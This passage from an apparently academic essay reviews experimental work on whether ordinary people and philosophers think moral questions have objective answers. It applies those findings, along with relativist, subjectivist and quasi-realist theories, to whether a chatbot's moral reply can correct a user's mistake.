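When the online participants thought about science, morality, convention and preference in general, they were much less likely to believe in objective error about morality than about science, and about as likely as for conventions or preferences. With specific statements, they were slightly more likely to believe in objective error about morality than about preferences, but no more likely than about conventions. The participants had also sorted the statements into the four subjects themselves, and by this sorting, belief in objective error was higher for morality than for either convention or preference. The philosophers also believed in objective error more often for the specific moral statements than for conventions or preferences, though far less often than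 for science.

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most people would not see a chatbot's reply about assisted dying as correcting an objective mistake, but the figures for science give reason for caution. Fewer than half of the online participants' answers about the scientific statements allowed for objective error, and one of those statements was that the earth is flat. Most Americans surely don't think that the shape of the earth depends on anyone's beliefs.

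The third reply may be partly responsible. "It is not possible to make an error about this question" could mean either that the question has no right answer or that the answer is too obvious to get wrong. Someone who thought that nobody could be mistaken about whether the earth is flat might choose this reply and count as a non-objectivist. The same could happen with a question about selling children on the internet.

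The answers about knowledge give a rough check on this, because people can still know an answer that is obvious. In 68% of answers about the scientific statements, participants said that objective knowledge was possible, 22 percentage points more than for error. For the moral statements, they said so in 33% of answers, 5 points more than for error. Obviousness may therefore explain much of the strange result for science, but seems to explain much less of the result for morality.

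Pölzler and colleagues defend their measure by noting that other studies found a surprising amount of non-objectivism about science. In Sackris and Beebe's work it averaged 40%. The philosophers' answers are a better defence, because philosophers presumably understood the questions well. Of their answers about the scientific statements, 79% were objectivist, compared with 30% of those about the moral ones. It seems safe to conclude that people believe in objective error less readily about morality than about science, though the exact percentages are much less reliable.

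The phrase "objective truth" could also have misled people. Pölzler and colleagues cite evidence from Bush and Moss that almost half the participants in a preliminary study connected moral objectivity with subjectivism or with disagreements about facts. They think the contrast between the three replies made the intended meaning clear to many people, but accept that some may have misunderstood it. None of the replies suited quasi-realists, who talk of moral error without believing in objective moral facts.

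The percentages also don't show how many people chose the second reply and how many chose the third, although only those who chose the second believe in moral mistakes of any sort. Of the two, only the second reply leaves room for a chatbot to correct someone, for example by showing them that their verdict on assisted dying doesn't fit their other beliefs.

### Replies from defenders of folk objectivism

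Brink has said that his claim about common sense described what moral thought and practice presuppose. He was not predicting the results of an opinion poll, and he was not concerned with "unreflective and untutored" views. On one reading of this reply, people would be objectivists if they thought carefully about the question.

Pölzler and colleagues surveyed philosophers partly to test this idea, asking them to set aside their theories and report the commitments that guide them in ordinary life. The philosophers accepted that objective error was possible in only 51% of their answers about morality in general and 30% of their answers about specific moral statements. This counts against the reply, but not decisively. Philosophers tend to be more educated and less religious than other people, and it is hard to know whether someone who has spent years on a theory can set it aside for a survey.

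Enoch bases his defense of folk objectivism on the commitments implicit in how people argue and judge. He thinks it means little if many students call themselves relativists. A questionnaire may not reveal these commitments, because people may be unaware of them. *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* describes an attempt to measure them with an implicit association test, which estimates how closely people associate ideas from how quickly they respond.

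In this test, 213 online participants used two keys to sort words and phrases into categories. In one round, "Morality" shared a key with "Personal Preference (Subjective)", and "Science (Objective)" had the other key. In another, morality shared a key with science. The researchers took faster sorting when morality was paired with preference as evidence that people associate morality more closely with preference than with science. A second version replaced preference with social convention.

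On the implicit test, people responded faster when morality shared a response key with preference or convention than when it shared one with science. The difference was moderate, with average scores of .37 for preference and .52 for convention, where 0 means no difference in speed. Even the words "rape" and "genocide" followed this pattern. But when the same people answered an ordinary disagreement question about whether rape is wrong, 80% gave objectivist answers. Participants' scores on the implicit test did not correlate with their scores on any of the ordinary measures.

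This may be because people's automatic thinking about morality is separate from their considered opinions, or because the test did not measure beliefs about objectivity. The researchers acknowledge that morality, convention and preference all concern human affairs, whereas many of the science items were about methods. Someone who is certain that rape is objectively wrong could still find it easier to group "rape" with other words about how people behave than with "conducting measurements". I think this makes the test weak evidence against Enoch, whose claim is about how people reason and argue, not which words they associate.

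### How far people vary between issues

The ordinary questions in *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* give clearer evidence. On average, 45% of answers to the disagreement questions about morality were objectivist, compared with 79% for science, 18% for convention and 5% for preference. But answers about morality varied widely by issue. Across three kinds of question, about 70% of answers were objectivist on whether rape is wrong, compared with about 22% on whether we have a moral duty to help the needy and on whether Martin Luther King was admirably brave.

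The researchers had decided which questions were moral, but participants often disagreed. Participants classified only 69% of these questions as moral and the rest as matters of convention or preference. When the researchers counted only the questions that each participant considered moral, the objectivist share on the disagreement task rose from 45% to 60%. This may be because people are more objectivist about issues they consider moral, or because they are more likely to classify extreme cases such as rape as moral. Either way, whether most answers on this task count as objectivist depends on whether the researchers or the participants decide which questions are moral.

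The differences between issues have been much more stable than the overall percentages. In repetitions of Goodwin and Darley's study reviewed by Pölzler and Wright, participants decided for themselves which statements were moral. Among statements that most of them considered moral, the share of objectivist ratings ranged from 5% to 85%. Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, considers this variation well established but cautions that surveys usually record first reactions and may miss what people would say after reflection. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, took it as established that ordinary people do not consistently treat moral questions as either objective or relative.

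Hopster also warns against drawing conclusions about morality as a whole from a few examples. An average based mostly on robbery and cheating will look objectivist, while one that includes flags and factory farming will not. No one has shown which selection of statements fairly represents the moral questions people face, which is as much a problem for the claim that people generally reject objectivism as for the claim that they generally accept it.

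There is less evidence from outside the United States. In the first survey on moral error, 398 of the 409 participants were American. The philosophers were more varied, but they included only 12 Croatians and 9 Chinese, too few to compare countries. Pölzler and Wright cite 2015 cross-cultural research by James Beebe and colleagues, which found that people are more objectivist about moral statements they agree with more strongly and think are more widely accepted. That suggests some of the same influences operate in other countries, but it does not show that people there are equally objectivist overall.

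A defender of folk objectivism could accept this variation and still say that anyone who thinks rape is objectively wrong believes in objective moral truth. Pölzler replies that objectivism, as philosophers usually understand it, is a claim about all moral statements, so someone who makes exceptions is not an objectivist. This is a demanding standard, and Pölzler and colleagues leave open how many people would need to be objectivists, or about how many of their judgements, for folk objectivism to be true. However these questions are settled, a user who thinks there is a fact about whether robbery is wrong, but regards assisted dying as a matter of opinion, could feel corrected by a chatbot about robbery and merely contradicted about assisted dying.

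## What makes a moral claim look like a fact

Robbery and assisted dying differ in several ways. Nearly everyone condemns robbery, it has an unwilling victim, and hardly anyone defends it in public. Any of these differences could explain why people more readily treat the wrongness of robbery as a fact, and comparing the two issues can't show which ones matter. Researchers have therefore tried to isolate the effect of each.

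### How many people seem to agree

Goodwin and Darley (2012), in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*, examined whether people see a moral belief as more objective when they think more people share it. Sarkissian (2016) describes the correlational part of this work in *Aspects of Folk Morality*. Participants considered acts such as saving a drowning person, or assaulting someone for insulting their favourite sports team. For each act, they said how far there could be a true judgement about it, whether someone who disagreed with them would be wrong, and what percentage of Americans would call it good or bad. The more agreement they expected, the more objective they took the matter to be.

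Participants also agreed more strongly with the claims they thought were widely shared, so strength of agreement might have produced the correlation. But Moss and colleagues report that perceived consensus still predicted objectivity after Goodwin and Darley controlled for how strongly each person agreed.

According to Beebe's *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments*, Goodwin and Darley then tested the effect of consensus by giving students made-up figures for how many others at their university shared their view of an ethical issue. Students told that a majority agreed with them were more likely to say the issue had a correct answer than students told that far fewer did. Because the figures were invented, actual agreement cannot explain the difference.

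Beebe's own experiments tested the effect of reminding people of disagreement. In the first, 192 students at the University at Buffalo answered a disagreement measure about each claim and then estimated how much people in their society disagreed about it. In the second, 195 students made the estimate first. The share of objectivist answers about ethical claims was 34% in the first group and 29% in the second, while answers about facts and taste did not differ significantly. The difference for ethical claims is small and only just statistically significant, but it fits Goodwin and Darley's result.

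Beebe's first experiment also helps to separate perceived consensus from certainty. Students were more objectivist about claims on which they held strong opinions, and less objectivist about claims they thought were widely disputed. Yet they tended to hold stronger opinions on the disputed claims. If perceived consensus were the same thing as certainty, they should have held weaker opinions on those claims.

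Ayars and Nichols argue in *Rational learners and metaethics* that people treat agreement among others as evidence about whether a question has a right answer, and that this is reasonable. They call a claim "universally" true if its truth doesn't vary with the perspective of the person judging it, which is close to what objectivism means here. In their experiments, as Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols summarise them in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, people were more likely to treat a moral claim as universally true after hearing that the vast majority agreed about it than after hearing that a bare majority did.

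An invented example shows why the inference can be reasonable. Someone asks ten people whether an act is wrong, and at least nine give the same answer. If the question has one right answer and each person has an 80% chance of finding it, this much agreement occurs about 38% of the time. If the answer depends on each person's own standards, and those standards are evenly split in the population, it occurs only about 2% of the time. Such agreement should therefore move an undecided person some way towards thinking there is one right answer. A five-five split should move them the other way, since it is about nine times as likely if the answer depends on personal standards.

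However, the example assumes that people with relative standards would have different standards. Nearly everyone in London agrees that January is a winter month, even though it is a summer month in Sydney. Similarly, a whole society could agree about a moral question because its members grew up with the same standards.

It also assumes that the ten people made up their minds separately. If nine of them copied the first, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's opinion. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, argue that the reasoning Ayars and Nichols describe would itself undermine this independence. A woman might see that most people disagree with her, conclude that the question has a right answer, and join the majority to be consistent. The next person to count opinions would then find a bigger majority, although nobody had learned anything new about the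 act.

Goodwin and Darley's students may not have become objectivists. A cultural relativist who heard that most of the community condemns an act would also have more reason to say that there is a correct answer about it. The experiments show that consensus affects whether people think a moral question has a correct answer, but they don't show how often people think that answer is independent of what anyone thinks.

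### Wrongs, good deeds and close calls

Goodwin and Darley (2012) also found that people treat claims about wrongdoing as more objective than claims about good deeds. Their 2008 results had suggested the same, since far more students called the statement about bank robbery true than the one about giving to charity.

Heiphetz and Young (2016) note in *Can only one person be right?* that people usually regard avoiding harm as obligatory and helping as admirable but optional. This may make the difference smaller than it looks. A student who says that whether a donation is good is a matter of opinion might mean only that nobody has to donate, which an objectivist could accept.

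Rose and Nichols, in *From Punishment to Universalism*, propose that a desire to punish is partly responsible. On this account, people may want to see the robber punished before they have decided that the rule he broke binds everyone, and therefore treat it as binding on him whatever he thinks of it. That would help to explain the asymmetry, since people have no desire to punish a donor.

Heiphetz and Young mainly wanted to compare widely shared moral beliefs with controversial ones. They presented 84 children aged four to six and 49 adults with pairs of people who disagreed, and asked whether only one person could be right or both could. Some disagreements were about a good act and a bad one, such as whether it is better to share with someone or pull their hair. Others were about two acts that adults had rated equally good or equally bad, such as stomping on someone's foot and hitting them.

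Both age groups were more likely to say "only one" about the widely shared beliefs. Adults said it less often about these beliefs than about facts, but much more often than about the comparisons between bad acts, a difference of 1.34 standard deviations. For comparisons between two good acts, every adult said both people could be right. Children treated the shared moral beliefs just as they treated facts. They were also more likely than adults to say "only one" about everything except facts, where the two groups did not differ. A second experiment, with 137 children and 119 adults, produced the same pattern for moral beliefs.

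Participants in the first experiment also reported how certain they were of each belief. Their certainty did not reliably predict whether they said that only one person could be right, which is further evidence that such answers measure more than confidence.

But "controversial" is an odd word for these comparisons, since the public doesn't argue about whether stomping is worse than hitting. Someone who says that both people can be right may think that the two acts are about equally bad, or that the answer depends on the force of the blow. The same pattern appeared in Heiphetz and Young's third experiment, which used questions closer to real disputes, including whether it is okay to tell small, well-meant lies, so close comparisons don't fully explain it. Real controversies such as assisted dying differ from both sets of questions, because many people on each side think the other side is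 plainly wrong.

### Judges from other cultures

Asking about people from two cultures, as Nichols did in 2004, can reveal relativists whom other questions miss. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected in *Folk Moral Relativism* that people think of morality much as they think of the seasons. Two people in Boston can't both be right if one calls January a winter month and the other a summer month, but a Bostonian and an Australian can.

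To test this, the researchers gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York two cases. In one, a man kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, a man tries out a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, one of the student's classmates thinks the act is wrong, and a second judge thinks it is permissible. The second judge was either another student at the college; a member of an invented Amazonian warrior tribe called the Mamilons; or a Pentar, an alien whose main goal is to fill the universe with pentagons. Students rated how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. Their agreement fell steadily as the second judge became more foreign.

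Follow-up experiments ruled out some simple explanations. The pattern also appeared among 151 students in Singapore, so it was not just an American reluctance to criticise other cultures. It persisted when 61 students considered all three judges, which suggests that they were willing to stand by the difference in their answers. When the dispute with a Mamilon was about whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew there in a helicopter, or about whether pasta grows on trees, students mostly said that somebody had to be wrong, so their tolerance did not extend to everything a Mamilon might believe.

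Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) suspected in *Folk Moral Objectivism* that participants were imagining a misunderstanding. A Mamilon might think the stabbing was part of a ritual the victim had consented to. The two judges would then have different acts in mind, and even a firm objectivist could say that both were right.

The researchers repeated the experiment with about 600 American adults and found much the same pattern. They then asked what participants had assumed about the second judge. Participants mostly assumed that an American judge understood the victim's aversion to harm (an average of 5.7 out of 7), but were less likely to assume this of a Mamilon (4.5) or a Pentar (3.4). Those who assumed that the judge understood gave more objectivist answers, though the judge's origin still made some difference after the researchers controlled for these assumptions.

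In their next experiment, Sousa and colleagues described the acts more fully. The murdered child was healthy, and the stabbing victim was innocent and stabbed against their will. The 244 participants said whether only the judge who condemned the act was correct, both judges were correct, or there was no truth of the matter. The first answer counted as objectivist.

| | Second judge is American | Second judge is a Mamilon | Second judge is a Pentar |
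|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (average agreement that someone must be wrong, 1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Repeat with American adults (same scale) | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Fuller descriptions (objectivist answers) | 82% | 74% | 53% |

With the fuller descriptions, the difference between the American and the Mamilon was no longer statistically significant, but answers about the Pentar remained divided. Sousa and colleagues thought this was because they had described Pentars as unable to feel pain, which could suggest that a Pentar would not understand why being stabbed is bad. In a third experiment, they told some participants that the alien understood that people don't want to be stabbed because it hurts. Objectivist answers rose from 48% to 70%, even though this alien still could not feel pain.

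This is strong evidence that misunderstanding explains much of the original result. It doesn't show that cultural distance never matters, because the acts were chosen to be shocking and at least a quarter of participants still gave non-objectivist answers when the alien understood. Pölzler and Wright asked about issues such as abortion and the death penalty, and found many people willing to say that two judges from different cultures could both be right. Someone could consistently think that a random stabbing is unacceptable whatever a culture's standards, and that societies may legitimately differ over assisted dying.

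Sousa and colleagues think that injustice makes a harmful act seem objectively wrong. In their final experiment, 254 people read about a man whose own society approves of what he does, and considered an outsider's claim that the act was wrong regardless of cultural norms. When the man suffocated a healthy child because of its looks, 92% of participants said the outsider was correct, compared with 37% when the child was dying of a painful, contagious disease. The perceived injustice of the act predicted participants' answers in every comparison, whereas the amount of pain they thought it caused did not.

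The 37% has another explanation, however. Participants who thought it was objectively permissible to end the dying child's suffering would also have said the outsider was incorrect. The experiment shows that injustice affects whether people call an act objectively wrong, but it does not show whether they think questions about mercy killing have no objective answer, which is what matters for assisted dying.

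### What people signal by taking a stance

Moss and colleagues propose a single explanation for many of these influences: when people say a moral question has only one right answer, they signal that they won't tolerate disagreement about it, and when they say both sides can be right, they signal that they will. This would explain the effect of consensus without assuming that people reason from evidence, since someone who shares the majority's view has many allies to impress by standing firm and few opponents to offend. It would also fit Fisher and colleagues' finding that people are less objectivist after cooperative discussions than after competitive ones.

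This works only if other people notice the signal. In the first study, 210 Americans read a survey answer from a man called John, who said either that a moral disagreement can have at most one correct answer or that each side can be correct by its own standards. They rated the relativist John as more tolerant and empathic, of better moral character, and more desirable as a friend or colleague. Results were similar in a second study, where 200 people rated an objectivist and a relativist together, except that participants also saw the objectivist as more serious about morality.

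These two studies mentioned no particular moral issue. In the third, 440 people each evaluated 16 supposed respondents who agreed or disagreed with them about specific issues, drawn from a set of 44. Participants thought better of a relativist's character when the respondent disagreed with them, but on average thought better of an objectivist's when the respondent agreed. They rated relativists as more tolerant in both cases. The objectivists' advantage was largest for issues such as father-daughter incest and firing on a crowd, where it is presumably alarming to hear a supposed ally say that both sides can be right.

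The fourth study tested whether people understand these incentives. Moss and colleagues asked 352 people for their honest view of whether a moral disagreement could have more than one correct answer. They then asked how participants would answer to look good to someone who agreed with them, and to someone who disagreed. Participants chose relativist answers more often for the person who disagreed. When asked what mattered more for making a good impression, 67% chose appearing tolerant for the person who disagreed, compared with 21% for the person who agreed.

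However, people can know how to make a good impression without trying to make one when they give their own opinion. Only the fifth study tested whether an audience changes people's answers when they haven't been told to impress anyone. The researchers told one group of the 1,094 participants that a future participant who agreed with them would see and evaluate their answers, and told a second group that someone who disagreed would. A third group expected no evaluation. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave relativist answers.

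Moss and colleagues suspect that an anonymous stranger on the internet was not a strong enough audience. They also note that participants in every group knew the researchers would see their answers, and that people may respond to what their society generally thinks instead of to one evaluator. These explanations are reasonable, but the prediction still failed in a large study. The first four studies make a good case that objectivist and relativist statements affect what people think of the speaker. Whether people take one stance or the other because of this effect is still a hypothesis, and Ayars and Nichols's account of the consensus effect does not depend on it.

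### When a chatbot reports agreement

If a chatbot tells a user that most people consider assisted dying permissible, it gives the same sort of information that Goodwin and Darley gave their students. The user may become more confident that assisted dying is permissible, and may also become more inclined to think that the question has a right answer (a rise in claim objectivity). The second change could make the reply feel more like a correction, because a user who sees the matter as one of opinion would not think they had made a mistake. This is an inference from experiments in which researchers supplied the figures, and no study seems to have tested it with a chatbot.

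The two changes could also reinforce each other. Sytsma and colleagues reason that someone who thinks a question has a single answer should pay more attention to the majority, because the minority is probably mistaken, whereas a relativist can regard both groups as right. They built this assumption into a computer simulation of 1,000 people. Those who believed in a single answer switched sides when they estimated that at least 70% of the population disagreed with them. Relativists switched only if 95% agreement first persuaded them that there was a single answer.

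When everyone started out believing in a single answer, the population quickly reached complete agreement unless opinion was almost evenly divided at the start. When everyone started as a relativist, populations with about a third to nearly two-thirds on one side never reached complete agreement during the simulation. But the simulation only shows what follows from its rules, and Sytsma and colleagues say it is an open empirical question whether real people's beliefs about objectivity affect their moral beliefs in this way. If they do, "most people agree" could first make the question look factual to a user and then make the majority look like good evidence about the fact.

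The effect of saying "ethicists agree" is harder to predict. The figures in Goodwin and Darley's experiment were about fellow students, and a user might give specialists more weight because they have thought about the question for longer. But many people are uncomfortable deferring to experts about morality. Ethicists also read and teach one another's work, so a hundred of them agreeing is not a hundred separate findings. Public opinion could have a similar problem. If a chatbot tells many users what the majority thinks and some of them adopt that view, the majority in the next survey would partly reflect the chatbot's reports.

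Any effect would probably vary by issue. According to Moss and colleagues, Ayars and Nichols think some questions are so plainly relative or universal that no level of agreement would change people's minds about them. Users don't need to know how many people agree to decide whether random stabbing is really wrong. Assisted dying leaves more room for influence, but many users already know that people disagree about it and may not believe a chatbot that reports a consensus. A reply that mentions the disagreement could make the claim seem slightly less objective, if Beebe's result carries over.

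Other features of a conversation might work against such a reminder. In another of Beebe's experiments, 43% of answers about ethical claims were objectivist when the person who disagreed was a named student with a stated degree subject, such as "Madeline B., a senior biology major", compared with 34% when the person was just "someone". A chatbot that argues back is a more specific opponent than "someone", but nobody knows whether people respond to it as they would to a named student.

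A user who feels corrected by "most people agree" may have been wrong only about public opinion. Someone who thought most people in their country opposed assisted dying, and learns that most support it, was mistaken about what others think. For a cultural relativist, that could be a moral mistake too, but an objectivist still has to decide whether the majority is right.

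## What being morally corrected means on different views of morality

Whether a user can discover a moral mistake, and not just a mistake about public opinion, depends on what moral beliefs are about. The main views of morality differ on that, but they agree about one common case, in which a message changes a person's moral view by supplying a fact.

Suppose Maya eats pork and sees nothing wrong with it. A chatbot tells her that many breeding sows live in crates too narrow to turn around in, and that they show signs of severe distress. She looks this up, finds it is true, and decides that buying the pork is wrong. She reasons from a factual premise, that producing this pork makes pigs suffer badly, and a moral premise, that it is wrong to pay for severe suffering just to enjoy a meal. She already accepted the moral premise, so the chatbot corrected her only about the facts of how pigs live.

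Leo already knows all this and eats pork anyway, because he thinks animal suffering doesn't matter morally. If the chatbot replies that it does matter, it challenges his moral premise, and more information about pigs may not help. Philosophers call a moral disagreement "pure" when the two sides agree on all the relevant non-moral facts. It can be hard to tell whether a real disagreement is pure. Chamberlain, in *Moral realism, quasi-realism and moral steadfastness*, acknowledges that many people who condemn homosexuality also believe it harms society, though others treat it as wrong in itself. Disputes about assisted dying also mix moral principles with predictions, for example about whether legalising it would put pressure on frail patients.

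A single word can both describe something and encourage an attitude toward it. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), compares "elderly spinster" with "old maid". Both phrases describe the same woman, but the second invites contempt. A chatbot could tell Maya that sows are "confined" or that they are "imprisoned". She could check the facts in either case, but the second word also encourages her to disapprove.

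### What a listener can learn from a bare verdict

Priya, an objectivist, is 70% sure that an act is permissible and 30% sure that it is wrong. An adviser tells her that it is wrong but gives no reasons. She thinks this adviser gets such questions right 80% of the time, both when the act is wrong and when it is permissible. How sure should she now be that it is permissible?

Imagine 100 acts about which she is equally unsure. If her confidence is well placed, about 70 of them are permissible and 30 are wrong. The adviser mistakenly condemns 20% of the permissible acts, which is 14, and correctly condemns 80% of the wrong ones, which is 24. That makes 38 condemned acts, of which 14 are permissible, so Priya's confidence should fall to 14/38, or about 37%. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

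P(permissible, given the verdict "wrong") = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

If the adviser were right only half the time, it would condemn 35 of the permissible acts and 15 of the wrong ones. Priya's confidence would stay at 35/50, or 70%. The table gives the results for other levels of reliability and for a listener who starts 90% sure.

| How often the adviser is right | Confidence after "it is wrong", starting from 70% | Starting from 90% |
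|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 60% | 61% | 86% |
| 70% | 50% | 79% |
| 80% | 37% | 69% |
| 90% | 21% | 50% |

A single verdict should change a listener's mind only if the adviser's reliability exceeds the listener's initial confidence. The calculation also assumes that the adviser is as likely to condemn a permissible act as to approve a wrong one. An overly harsh adviser might condemn 95% of wrong acts but also half of the permissible ones. Priya's confidence would then fall only to 55%.

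After hearing from the adviser who is right 80% of the time, Priya could fairly say she was probably mistaken. But she would not know what makes the act wrong, so she would have to ask again about the next case, whereas Maya can apply what she learned about pigs to hens in cages.

The 80% is the hardest number to justify because Priya can check a moral adviser only against moral answers she already trusts, whereas she could check a weather forecaster against the weather. An adviser who shares her mistakes will therefore seem more reliable to her than one who doesn't.

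People often respond to moral disagreement differently from the way they respond to disagreement about arithmetic. Chamberlain borrows an example from the philosophers Fritz and McPherson, in which someone calculates that an 18% tip on $45 is $8.10 and then finds that their friends got $8.20. Most people would become less sure of their answer, even though $8.10 is correct. But people who think homosexuality is permissible often stay just as sure of it, even though they know that an enormous number of people have disagreed.

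Chamberlain argues that this steadfastness is a problem for philosophers who believe in moral facts and compare moral knowledge to mathematical knowledge, and that quasi-realism explains it better. But the evidence that people are steadfast is mainly everyday observation. Objectivists can also reply that someone who is sure enough that homosexuality is permissible can take an adviser's condemnation of it as a sign that the adviser is unreliable, much as we would distrust a calculator that gave 2 + 2 as 5. An objectivist can therefore hear a contrary verdict without feeling corrected.

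### Correction without objectivism

Priya's calculation requires only that the question has an answer and that the adviser is more likely than chance to get it right, so she need not be an objectivist to use it. Daniel, a cultural relativist, thinks that an act is wrong if his culture's norms forbid it. If he is 70% sure that they permit it, and thinks the adviser is right about them 80% of the time, his confidence should also fall to 37% when the adviser says they forbid it. He may find it easier than Priya to check the adviser's record, since he can compare its past verdicts with surveys, customs and what his neighbours say.

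How far Daniel's whole society could be mistaken depends on what he means by its norms. Stevenson considers the theory, which he attributes roughly to David Hume, that "good" means "approved by most people". If so, we could prove a moral claim by taking a vote. A more complicated version says that "good" means most people *would* approve if they knew the thing's nature and consequences. An adviser could then be right to contradict the vote, because voters may not know these facts.

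Stevenson rejects both versions as accounts of what "good" means. An aristocrat could deny, without misusing the word, that majority approval has anything to do with goodness, however well informed the majority is. This is a serious objection to defining "good" by majority approval, but it doesn't show that someone who accepts the definition can never discover a moral mistake.

A relativist needs to know which culture the adviser is talking about. Suppose a woman who grew up in Seoul and lives in Toronto asks whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home. The adviser might report Canadian norms accurately and still not correct her, if Korean norms are the ones that apply to her. Relativists also have trouble with reformers, because if moral truth is whatever a society approves of, the first person to condemn slavery in a slave-owning society was mistaken. A relativist can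 avoid this conclusion if the society had deeper standards, such as a belief in fairness, that slavery violated.

On the simplest kind of subjectivism, which Stevenson attributes to Thomas Hobbes, "good" means "desired by me". When one person says "This is good" and another says "No, it isn't", the first means "I desire this" and the second means "That isn't so, for I don't." Stevenson points out that they are not contradicting each other. An adviser's "It is wrong" would likewise describe only the adviser, and a subjectivist could learn from it only if the subjectivist and the adviser had similar standards.

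Subjectivists can still make moral mistakes, by misjudging what they want or failing to see what their commitments imply. Rosa thinks that patients may refuse life-saving treatment, because only their own wishes matter, and that assisted dying is never permissible. She doesn't notice that her reason for the first belief counts against the second until an adviser points it out. The adviser has shown her that she must give something up, but not what. She might accept assisted dying, or decide that wishes are not all that matter, because helping someone to die differs from letting them die.

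Discovering this mistake could give Rosa the experience of correction, so a user who feels corrected has not thereby revealed a belief in objectivism.

### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

Relativists and subjectivists can explain moral mistakes because they think moral statements report something, such as a culture's norms or a person's desires. Stevenson thought such theories missed the main point of moral language, which is to influence people. When we tell a man that he oughtn't to steal, we are trying to get him to disapprove of stealing, not just to inform him that people disapprove of it. Stevenson compared the older theories to describing a desert and his own to irrigating it.

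He therefore distinguishes two ways of disagreeing. People disagree in belief when one believes something the other disbelieves. They disagree in interest, or in attitude as he later put it, when one favours something, the other opposes it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. In his example, one person wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. The first mentions that a Greta Garbo film is showing, and the second replies that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Each offers a fact in the hope of changing what the other wants.

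This works when a disagreement in attitude comes from a disagreement in belief, as it did with Maya. Even then, Stevenson denies that the facts are evidence for the moral judgement. "We'll catch cold" is a reason for closing the door, but it isn't evidence for the command "Close the door."

Other disagreements do not depend on the facts. Stevenson imagines two people arguing about whether state payments to people without work would be good. They agree on all the consequences, but one is sympathetic to the poor and the other is cold. He thinks no rational method could settle their argument. The sympathetic man could still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold man comes to "see life through different eyes". Stevenson calls this method persuasive rather than rational, but sees no reason to scorn it, since our personalities can grow only through such contact with others.

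The cold man might say afterwards that he had been blind to something, but on Stevenson's account he had made no factual mistake and had gained a new attitude. Priya's sum also has no obvious place in this account, because if "it is wrong" mainly serves to influence people, it is unclear what an adviser could be right about 80% of the time.

It is also unclear whose attitude a chatbot would be expressing. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that current AI systems have no ethics of their own, and that the principles they follow extend the ethics of their designers and sometimes their users. If so, a chatbot's "It is wrong" might express the attitudes of a company, or of nobody in particular, and still influence a user as a friend's disapproval would.

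### How an expressivist can admit to being wrong

Quasi-realists want to be able to say that the cold man was mistaken. They usually hold that calling a claim true adds nothing to making the claim. On this view, "It is true that stealing is wrong" expresses the same disapproval as "Stealing is wrong," and calling someone else's moral view mistaken is just disagreeing with it. But Gamester (2022) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that this gives a person who thinks eating meat is wrong no way to make sense of the thought that they *themselves* might be mistaken.

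*Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley, 2018) quotes a passage from Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* (1998) on what it means to worry that one's own moral views are mistaken. Blackburn thinks other people form bad opinions when they lack qualities he admires, namely "information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination, coherence", and that it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So when he worries that he might be mistaken, he is worrying that he would change his mind if he had more of these qualities. He compares examining his views to inspecting a boat at sea, where a sailor has to stand on one part while checking the others.

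Blackburn is explaining what people are thinking when they think their moral views might be wrong. He is not defining a moral mistake as whatever an improved person would reject. If eating meat is wrong, it may be wrong because animals suffer, regardless of what anyone thinks.

His account lets expressivists distinguish being corrected from merely being persuaded. Suppose the cold man changes his mind about the dole after a week with an unemployed family, and comes to regard his old view as a failure of imagination. By standards he accepts, he has discovered a mistake. If he had changed his mind because his opponent flattered him or wore him down, he would probably not regard the change as an improvement once he realized what had caused it.

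A quasi-realist might also be able to use Priya's sum, by treating an adviser's verdict as evidence of what the quasi-realist would think if better informed and more imaginative. But the sum needs degrees of confidence, and Ridge (2015), who defends expressivism, grants in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* that it is not obvious how expressivists should understand confidence in moral claims. Michael Smith argued that expressivists cannot separate a judgement's certainty from its importance. Someone can be certain that littering is slightly wrong but unsure whether eating meat is gravely wrong. If a moral judgement is an attitude like a desire, its strength might represent either certainty or importance, but it is hard to see how it could represent both. Ridge is cautiously optimistic that expressivists can solve this problem.

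### Egan's objection

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan argues that Blackburn's account fails for the deepest moral mistakes. Egan calls a belief stable if it would survive every change that the person holding it would see as an improvement. Bex-Priestley illustrates this with an imaginary Caligula whose outlook is perfectly coherent and who thinks torturing people is the thing to do. Nothing that Caligula would count as an improvement would change his mind, yet most of us would say he is wrong.

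Nadia, a quasi-realist, wonders whether one of her own beliefs might be stable and mistaken in the same way. On Blackburn's account, as Egan reads it, her belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to abandon it, and no improvement would if the belief is stable. Nadia can therefore think that Caligula is stuck in a moral error, but she cannot coherently think that she might be stuck in one herself. Egan concludes that quasi-realists are smug in just the way Blackburn wanted to avoid. Objectivists avoid this problem because they can say that Nadia's belief might be false even if no improvement would lead her to abandon it.

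Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that *are* improvements with changes that a person would *recognise* as improvements. A real improvement that Nadia wouldn't recognise could overturn a belief that is stable in Egan's sense. According to Bex-Priestley, Sebastian Köhler objects that Blackburn still hasn't explained what Nadia would be thinking if she thought, "I might be stably mistaken." When she asks what would improve her outlook, she has to answer by her own standards, so the two kinds of change look the same to her.

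Ridge thinks the objection confuses "would" with "could". Someone can be confident that a pen would fall if they dropped it, while admitting a remote possibility that a fairy would hold it up. Nadia can likewise be confident that no improvement would change her mind without ruling out that one could. If she were certain that no possible improvement could change her mind, she would be committed to thinking herself infallible on that point. Ridge says the fault would then lie with her excessive certainty, not with expressivism.

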